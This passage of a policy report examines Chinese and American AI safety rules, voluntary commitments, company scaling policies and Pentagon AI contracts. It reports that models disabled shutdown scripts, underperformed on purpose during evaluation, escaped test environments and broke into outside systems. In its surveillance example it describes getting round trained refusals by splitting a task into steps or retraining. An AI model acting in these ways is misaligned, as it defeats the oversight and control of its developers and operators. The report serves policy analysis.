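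The 2026 revision, TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架 3.0* (AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0), describes frontier risks much more concretely. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, deliberately underperformed when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of test environments into real systems. It lists AI agents that start cyberattacks on their own as a danger and sets the principle that AI must always remain under human control. The committee also calls innovation the "first priority" and treats foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk.

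The same document still covers content control. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, finds that version 3.0 covers the catastrophic risks under debate in Washington and adds others, such as illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. A Chinese official who speaks of "AI safety" may therefore mean rogue agents, banned political speech or both. So the number of safety documents Beijing issues is a poor measure of how much its developers test for frontier risks.

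The framework is guidance, but it can still affect companies because, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports, the CAC guides the committee's work, and companies and research institutes help with the drafting. According to OhmyNews, the framework shapes national standards, the standards shape rules for particular industries, and companies then put those rules into practice. The 2023 measures carried penalties from the start, whereas a frontier-risk norm in the framework must go through several more steps before a regulator can punish anyone for ignoring it.

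### Binding rules in 2026

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that after issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC did not rush to add more binding rules and kept its influence by updating the framework annually. The 2026 record partly supports this. Most of the new binding rules concern content, labelling or user protection.

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a Cybersecurity Law amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026 commits the government to strengthen risk assessment and safety oversight of AI, which gives regulators a basis for later rules but no specific test to impose on a developer. Rules for human-like companion services came into force on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*.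 In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed tougher enforcement mainly to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

The closest China has come to a frontier-risk duty is a policy on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued it in May. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. It names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leaves final decisions to users. Officials have also started drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would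 be the world's first.

Other work is at an earlier stage. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led test for models, but the test's declared targets are problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements). In November, AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports, described plans for standards covering AI from development to use. The reports gave no timetable.

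The ministries of commerce and science acted much faster on exports. On 16 October they proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of controlled exports. The additions are a draft, but according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the same announcement immediately required companies to register any export of the listed technologies in advance. This includes, for example, licensing such technology abroad or passing control of it to a foreign owner.

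According to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the draft would require an export licence for a frontier model that meets any of three tests: at least two trillion parameters, training with at least 10²⁶ operations, or a top-ten place on a leaderboard. California's SB 53 uses the same compute figure. The draft would also ban the export of frontier agents used by the military, and of AI that is very good at writing malicious code or escaping from test environments.

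A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the controls would help "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. They could keep some dangerous models from foreign buyers, which is one purpose of weight security. But registration does not require developers to test anything, and the draft excludes open-source technology that is already public. The draft also does not cover transfers to PLA units inside China, because those are not exports.

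### What military-civil fusion asks of companies

Chinese leaders have tried to join the civilian and defence economies for almost fifty years. Under Deng Xiaoping, from 1978, state arms makers produced civilian goods to support the wider economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies two aims of the policy: to let the PLA draw on the whole country's technology, and to use civilian suppliers to bring competition to an inefficient defence sector. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but the study finds no change in the aims.

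For a private company, the policy works mainly through encouragement. Officials have lowered some of the barriers that kept civilian firms out of military tenders, and registered suppliers can receive subsidies. A company that performs well on a public contract may be invited to bid for more profitable work that the PLA does not advertise. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also lists tax incentives for firms that adapt civilian products to military use.

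China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. Neither law requires an AI company to bid for a PLA contract in ordinary times, but the government can direct state-owned companies because it owns them.

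Bidding records also suggest that many firms want the work. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for the AI contracts in their study. But these records cover only companies that chose to bid, so they don't establish that a company could safely refuse. If party officials privately asked a leading developer for help, it could not count on the press coverage and legal protections that Google had when it left Project Maven.

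### Who sells AI to the PLA

CSET's study is the most detailed public account of these suppliers. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts range from language models and data systems to drones, logistics software and testing equipment.

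The notices listed 1,560 winners. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, after counting known subsidiaries with their parents, and divided them into three kinds.

| Kind of supplier | Disclosed contract value | Average contract | Most frequent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | China Electronics Technology Group (90 contracts) |
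| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92 contracts) |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital (20 contracts) |

The traditional defence sector still wins the most valuable work, and it supplied eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders. But 243 of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership, and together they won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and many advertised products for both civilian and military customers.

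These figures leave out the PLA's classified purchases and a set of notices from early 2023, and over a quarter of the notices give no price. The listed prices add up to $535.5 million, a tiny share of China's military spending. The researchers relied on what companies disclose about their owners, and they expect that many of the supposedly non-state firms have informal or hidden ties to the state. They also could not establish whether military-civil fusion had caused the spread of new suppliers.

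The study is better evidence about the PLA's use of AI in general than about frontier developers. The PLA's most successful non-state supplier in the study, iFlytek Digital, sold speech-processing, translation and decision-support systems. The well-known AI company iFlytek owned the firm until 2021, and iFlytek executives remained among the beneficiaries of its new ownership group. iFlytek, which is legally separate from iFlytek Digital but linked to it through these executives, signed the 2024 safety commitments.

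A companion CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years. It found projects in every domain of warfare, including decision-support systems and tools that combine sensor data. The Decoder reports that many of the requests set short deadlines so that the PLA could experiment quickly and at low cost.

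The PLA pays for some testing. In one contract, a subsidiary of a state aerospace group agreed to develop a way to verify the performance of sensors on the Rainbow-4 drone. This is a form of military assurance, since it checks whether equipment works. It is unclear whether the PLA also requires suppliers to test for frontier risks, such as a model that deceives its evaluators. A testing requirement would be in the contract's technical terms, whereas award notices list only the winner and usually the price.

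### DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM in military tenders

The most direct evidence about China's frontier developers comes from a joint investigation by two US House committees. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises their findings from PLA purchasing records. In October 2024, the PLA sought to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026, it sought servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. In a notice of 10 July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed environment where personnel practise on computer systems, and requested support with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

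These notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. They reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, and expressed "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company. Because the committees did not say what the visitors discussed, the visits are much weaker evidence than the notices, which name particular models and uses.

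Separately, the Financial Times reported in November 2025 on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba helped the PLA target the United States. Alibaba called the claims false. Such a denial can be true even if PLA officers use Qwen every day, because Alibaba has released models with downloadable weights and may never learn of a military user. The same applies to DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral.

PLA researchers also train models themselves. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many by researchers with military links. The researchers commonly used distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a powerful one. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a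 Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. The CAC's filing system would not apply to such a model, because the public never uses it.

### Whether civilian safety duties reach military models

On an optimistic view, state direction lets Beijing impose a safety duty on every developer at once. The filing system supports this view because a company cannot legally open a chatbot to the public without going through it. The export registration rule also supports it, since the rule took effect the day the ministries announced it. In the United States, by contrast, the FRONTIER Act still had not had a committee hearing months after its sponsors introduced it.

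The same chain of command extends to the armed forces. Xi heads both the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, and the party commission whose office operates as the CAC. Below him, the industry ministry helped issue the 2023 measures and the 2026 policy on agents. It also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that won 114 of the contracts in CSET's study. China's leaders would not need a new statute or a supplier's consent to require PLA suppliers to follow the agent policy.

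But Beijing has used this power mostly to regulate content. The detailed frontier-risk norms are still in a guidance document, and the mandatory standard on agents is a draft. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

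A more pessimistic view is that military work lies outside the civilian regulator's reach, and for the published rules, the evidence favours this view. The 2023 measures cover only public services, no military body helped to issue them, and the PLA can run open models on networks that the CAC does not supervise. TC260's framework treats the spread of AI-assisted hacking as a danger, while the PLA, in its tender for DeepSeek, sought a model that could support attacks. An army that wants this kind of help has a reason to remove a safeguard that makes the model refuse, even if, as the PLA could argue, any armed force needs to train for cyber warfare.

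Some safety work can reach the military through open weights even if the two groups of authorities never coordinate. If a developer trains a model not to deceive its users, a PLA unit that downloads the model benefits from that training. But TC260 notes in version 3.0 that users can weaken or remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Other protections depend on the organisation that runs the system. According to OhmyNews, the framework advises that each agent have its own identity and only the access it needs, and that a person approve high-risk actions. A PLA unit that built an agent from Qwen would have to adopt these measures itself.

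The PLA may already hold its suppliers to safety requirements under secret rules. Party officials can direct companies without leaving a public record, so the lack of a published order is weaker evidence that no requirement exists than it would be in a country that regulates mainly by statute. A PLA tender that required bidders to meet a TC260 standard, or a mandatory standard on agents with no exception for defence, would be much better evidence that civilian safety duties reach military suppliers.

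## What voluntary safety commitments say about military customers

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, whose models the PLA has named in its tenders, have all signed public safety pledges, as have most of the American developers that supply the Pentagon. In these voluntary pledges, companies could promise things that no legislature has required, such as testing every version they build for an army. But none of the promises in the four main sets of commitments mentions military customers. Whether a promise covers a military version therefore depends mainly on whether it applies to every deployment or only to public releases.

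### Four sets of promises

| Commitments | Signatories | Main promises | Would they cover a model supplied only to an army? | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Testing, public reports, protection of unreleased weights | Weight protection could; testing and reports are for public releases | No penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Danger thresholds, and no development or deployment if risks stay above them | Probably | No penalty |
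| China, December 2024 | 17 companies | Safety teams, testing before release, data security | Unclear | No penalty, but a state think tank asks for progress reports |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight | Probably | No penalty |

Seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made the first set of promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023). Eight more joined that September, including Palantir and Scale AI, which both do substantial defence work, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised red-teaming, or adversarial testing, for "all major public releases", and reports on their models' capabilities and limits, again only for public releases. If Halden, the hypothetical Californian developer, trained a model for an intelligence agency and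 sold it to no one else, these promises would require neither tests nor a report.

The promise to protect weights applies to unreleased models, so it could cover Halden's secret one. But promises about particular models apply only to those more powerful than the industry's best at the time. A version tuned for the Pentagon may be no more powerful than the original, in which case even the promise on weights would not cover it. The document treats national security as something for companies to protect, for example by testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Its closest reference to military use is a remark that cyber capabilities may have useful defensive applications.

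The British and South Korean governments obtained the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA policy archive, goes further than the White House pledges. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. Giving a model to a defence ministry is deployment in the ordinary sense of the word, so if Halden signed, it would have to assess its military version too.

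Companies may, however, take "deployment contexts" into account when they define their thresholds. Halden could decide that a capability it would never offer in a public chatbot was acceptable on a closed military network with a few hundred vetted users. That might be reasonable if the concern is theft or misuse by outsiders, but it would be less reasonable if the model might evade its users' control, because vetting users does little to prevent that.

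The Seoul text also lets a company's home government help set thresholds and receive details that the company withholds from the public. A government that is also a customer has an interest in lenient thresholds for the products it wants to buy. But its weapons laboratories may understand some of the dangers better than the developer does.

Many of the Seoul signatories have military links. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supply the Pentagon's classified networks, Mistral has an agreement with the French armed forces ministry, and G42's chairman is the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser. Zhipu signed at the summit, and MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies joined in February 2025. Signing did not always lead to a published policy. The twelve companies whose policies METR listed in December 2025 did not include Mistral or any Chinese company. AI Frontiers' *Is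 China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) had already concluded that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

China's voluntary commitments, translated in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), have 17 signatories, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Huawei, iFlytek and the state-owned China Mobile. The companies promised to test models before release and to prioritise their use in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The list does not mention defence, but the wording does not exclude it. The text also has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to stop. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that Beijing may have considered such red lines too restrictive when it wanted AI to strengthen the economy.

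The Chinese commitments have more state backing than the American or Seoul ones. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. CAICT then asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Singer adds that an earlier pledge by the same industry alliance, drawn up in 2019 and 2020, became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments could become binding in the same way, but a rule based on them would start from a text that leaves out defence.

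CAICT and other institutes published a revised version in July 2025. The bilingual text in 汪 (2025), *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, adds a promise to prevent the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" but doesn't define them. A company could read the phrase to include weapons or apply it only to criminals and terrorists.

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six American companies signed the most recent set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control that each company agreed to: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent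 outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. These promises apply to training and deployment and are not limited to public releases.

All six companies have supplied the US armed forces or opened their models to them. Their promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), matters particularly for that work. If a military unit orders a model to break into an enemy network, the intrusion is intended, so the promise doesn't prohibit it. The promise would still cover an agent that attacked a hospital its operators had not selected as a target.

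The outside audit may be harder to extend to military work. An auditor would need security clearances to examine a model on a classified network. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore ask its auditor to examine only the civilian service. The government has not set up a separate body to check. It has created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities, but one of the group's four leaders is Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, which buys the models.

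Trump described the Accord as morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Governments have done little to companies that were slow to keep earlier promises. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's testing institute the early access they had promised the previous November. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, the government replied by praising the new ones from Seoul (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

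### Compliance with the 2023 pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on any of these commitments. The researchers divided the eight pledges of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

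The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this pledge, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The lower one is more plausible because only five companies scored above zero and none above 66.7%, so the average across all 16 cannot exceed 20.8%.

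These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could weaken it. This makes defence suppliers especially hard to judge, because they may have strict security on classified projects but no permission to describe it.

The study also distinguishes between selling a model to the government and sharing safety information with it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored for sharing information, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian testing body, examine their models. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for government purchases. A purchase doesn't oblige the developer to disclose the results of its own dangerous-capability tests, although a Pentagon office might learn a great deal about a model by using it every day.

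The results do not show that defence suppliers in general keep their promises less well. Palantir and Scale AI scored 36.7%, but so did Inflection and Stability AI, which are not known mainly for defence work. Palantir and Scale AI also train few large models of their own, so some of the pledges do not fit them well. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all supply the Pentagon and scored between 66.7% and 76.7%. Scores correspond much more closely to membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, whose six members averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

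### Government customers in company safety policies

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own thresholds. The policies that METR compared in December 2025 mostly define them by what a model can do and whom it could help. Anthropic's policy at the time included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's first threshold for such weapons concerns help to "low to medium resourced actors".

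Once a model crosses a threshold like these, the developer has to strengthen its protections, and the definition doesn't depend on who the customer is. But a threshold written for novices is a poor measure of what a model could do for an army, which has its own experts. A few thresholds concern stronger actors. Anthropic had a higher one for substantial help to the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states, and Meta has one for well-resourced groups that develop new biological agents. Both are meant to guard against such actors, so they are awkward to apply when the actor is the developer's own government.

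The safeguards that follow are easier to relax for a government. METR describes them as measures to prevent "unauthorized use" of dangerous capabilities. An armed force with a contract is an authorised user, so a company that removes a filter for it may still be following its own policy. The five largest American developers' policies differ on this point.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave equivalent assurance. Anthropic's usage policy lets it make exceptions for selected government agencies, for instance to analyse foreign intelligence. In June 2025 it introduced Claude Gov models for American national security agencies, which refuse less often when handling classified material. Anthropic said it had put these models through the same safety testing as its others, but it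 did not publish separate results that outsiders could check.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, safeguards must be in place during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", so they would apply even to a model built for a single military customer. The framework also counts restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so a limited release to the Pentagon could satisfy it where a public release would not.

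Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a formal review before the general release of a model that has reached a threshold for misuse. Supplying a model to one ministry may not count as a general release, so the framework, read literally, might not require a review in that case. Google could still choose to do one.

Meta's framework commits the company to stop developing a model if it reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. This commitment applies before the model has any customers, so a later sale to the armed forces would not affect it.

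xAI's framework raises the possibility of reserving a future model's full functionality for trusted partners and government agencies. This is the most explicit preference for governments among the five policies. The framework also describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", and METR found that it includes a condition for halting deployment but none for halting development.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a framework's exception for government agencies can determine whether a developer has broken the law. If xAI's framework reserves a capability for government agencies, for example, xAI follows its framework when it supplies that capability to them. Developers can also revise their frameworks if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

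It is hard to establish how far the companies follow these policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (November 2025) found that all five companies had published a framework. It rated only two of the frameworks as substantially implemented, based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

### How usage policies changed as military work grew

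Usage policies contain the restrictions that most directly affect an army, and three companies loosened theirs in just over a year. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or injure people, and said it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on cybersecurity tools. By December it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Many people consider a drone defence a weapon system, so OpenAI had considerable room to interpret the remaining rule.

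The licence for Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone could download, prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024, Meta kept the ban but announced an exception for American defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence despite the ban. The ban was more likely to deter the American contractors Meta exempted than those researchers, because the contractors had lawyers and reputations to protect.

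In a February 2025 post, two Google executives explained why the company had withdrawn its weapons pledge. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together to support national security. The same day, Google DeepMind published an expanded Frontier Safety Framework, with more detail on security and on models that might deceive their developers. Google thus dropped a restriction on how its AI could be used while adding to its norms on frontier risks.

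The remaining restrictions protect less than they appear to if a purchase contract overrides the usage policy, as an "any lawful use" clause can.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the pauses that followed

Anthropic changed its safety policy rather than its usage policy. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. METR's count of eight policies with conditions for halting development predates this change.

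The timing of the rewrite alone is weak evidence that military work caused the change. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy during its dispute with the Pentagon, days before its designation as a supply chain risk. But the dispute concerned use restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Anthropic refused to give up, and the new condition in the safety policy refers to rival developers.

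Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work later in the year, after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Such pauses delay the next model but do not withdraw a finished one, so an armed force that already had a model could keep using it.

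OpenAI's announcement in late September was broader. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so on a literal reading the pause could have included AI agents that OpenAI supplied to the military. But news agencies generally described it as a pause in training, and OpenAI did not mention defence customers in that sentence. It is therefore unclear whether any military system stopped.

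OpenAI might not have been able to stop a military deployment by itself. If it serves a model from a cloud that its own engineers operate, it can suspend access, though the contract may limit its right to do so. If the Pentagon runs the model on its own servers, OpenAI needs the Pentagon's agreement to pause it. OpenAI's reported decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra leaves similar uncertainty, because cancelling a public release does not by itself rule out a restricted supply to government.

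### Military demand and commercial competition

Critics of military work may see these changes as one trend, in which defence money erodes safety promises. The evidence fits that view reasonably well for use restrictions, because OpenAI, Meta and Google would not have needed to loosen their rules about military work to compete for household users or in office software.

The order of events complicates the claim a little, because both companies changed their policies before the Pentagon's large contracts of July 2025. OpenAI did so about a year and a half before them, and Google five months before. The companies may have been motivated by money, in the hope of future sales, or they may have come to believe that democracies needed their help, which is the reason Google gave. Both explanations involve military demand.

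In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its frontier-risk commitments that lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic's 2026 condition also depends on what competitors do. Neither change mentions a military customer, and both would make sense for a company that sold only to businesses.

Anthropic is the most useful case for separating the two explanations because it faced both pressures at once. It kept the use restrictions that the Pentagon wanted removed, though this badly hurt its government business, and in the same weeks it loosened the pledge that could have put it behind its rivals. If military demand had been the main force, one would expect Anthropic to have dropped the restrictions and kept the pledge. But this is one company with unusually firm views about two uses, and a developer that depended more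 on defence revenue might have behaved differently.

The explanations also overlap, because developers compete for military customers. The Pentagon's plan to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release rewards companies that release early. A developer might shorten its tests to keep up with a rival, partly for fear of losing a defence contract. It would then make little sense to choose between the two explanations.

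Governments can also argue that commercial competition is a security matter because a pause at home would let a hostile state take the lead. This argument predates most of the contracts. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, after consulting the authorities. A company that accepts this reasoning could set aside a safety pledge for military reasons before it has any military customers.

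## What military purchase contracts require of AI developers

A developer can revise its own safety pledge whenever it likes, but it needs the customer's agreement to change a contract. A developer can use a purchase contract to hold an armed force to a restriction that would otherwise depend on goodwill. An armed force can also use a contract to free itself from the developer's restrictions, or to make the developer report dangers that no statute covers. Governments also add terms that have little to do with safety, such as requirements to keep data inside the country or to keep political opinions out of a chatbot's answers.

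### Five ways to enforce a surveillance ban

Suppose Halden bans using its model for mass domestic surveillance. A military analyst has a commercial dataset that records the movements of millions of American phones. She wants the model to find the phones that were at three protests, match them to home addresses and write a profile of each owner.

Halden's usage policy forbids this, but the policy binds the Pentagon only if the contract incorporates it. Even then, the parties can agree that the contract overrides the policy where they conflict.

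A contract clause banning domestic surveillance would bind the Pentagon directly. Halden could claim a breach or end the contract, but only if it learned of the analyst's project. The Pentagon might also dispute the definitions, arguing that profiling a few thousand protesters is not "mass" surveillance, or that sorting data it already owns is not surveillance at all.

If Halden has trained the model to decline such requests, the model may refuse to profile the protesters even when no one at the company is watching. The analyst could get around this by splitting the job into routine steps, such as sorting records by place and then looking up addresses. If the Pentagon holds the weights, its engineers might also be able to remove the refusal by retraining the model.

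Monitoring software could connect those steps. Developers run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers for signs of a forbidden use. These help only if Halden can run them where the model runs and is allowed to read the alerts.

If Halden's engineers have security clearances and work alongside the analyst, they might learn of a purpose that does not appear in any of her requests. But they see only the projects the Pentagon admits them to, and secrecy rules may stop them from telling their managers.

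An "any lawful use" clause removes the usage policy and, unless the parties write in an exception, any contractual ban on lawful conduct. It does not by itself remove trained refusals, monitoring software or cleared staff. The developer permits the use but does not promise that the model will do the job. To remove the technical layers too, the Pentagon needs further terms, such as one requiring the developer to adjust its filters. But monitoring and cleared staff are much less useful if the contract permits the use they detect. For example, Halden might see the analyst building her profiles but have no contractual ground to stop her.

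Her project may well be lawful. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's long-term location records from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling required a warrant for location data it bought. In a July 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the department regularly acquires vast commercial datasets with personal data on Americans, and called for the full wording of its AI contracts (Warren, 2026).

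### From the 2025 prototypes to the 2026 agreements

The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced a ceiling of $200 million for each of the four July 2025 agreements, so the figure doesn't show how much any developer received. According to Biddle, the prototypes built under these agreements became the basis for the AI tools now used on the Pentagon's classified networks.

In that period, a developer could still obtain limits on military use. *DOD Disavows Premier Partner, Anthropic* (Gates, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contract ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and domestic mass surveillance of Americans.

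Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected such limits in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused the wording, which led to its designation as a supply chain risk.

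Other orders in the memorandum affect what developers have to offer. Hegseth told the CDAO to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and make them a primary criterion in purchasing. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include safety requirements that exist only in department policy. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

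Hegseth also ordered the department to base funding decisions mainly on how much people use an AI system and how it affects their missions. This gives developers a commercial reason to reduce refusals even if no clause requires it. If one model keeps refusing an office worker's requests, the worker can switch to another, and the first developer's usage figures will fall.

Staff reach many of these models through GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Hegseth aims to put leading models in the hands of all three million military and civilian personnel, at every level of classification. By 1 May 2026, more than 1.3 million people had used the platform, according to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026). In five months, they had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Warren objected that the department was citing usage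 as evidence of success. The figures don't cover how often the models were wrong or what people used them for.

In the same release, the department said its eight classified-network agreements were for "lawful operational use". Some reports count seven companies because Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for secret data, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material. Because the department has several suppliers, it depends less on any one of them, so each developer has less power to make it accept a restriction.

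### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

The fullest public account of a military AI contract is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), in which the company quotes parts of its contract. Press reports are the main public source for the wording of Google's deal. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* draws on a report by The Information, a technology news site.

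| Term | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful purpose | Lawful operational use |
| Domestic surveillance | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance | Undisclosed |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | The system "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Undisclosed |
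| Safety filters | OpenAI says it keeps full control | Google must help change them at the government's request | Undisclosed |

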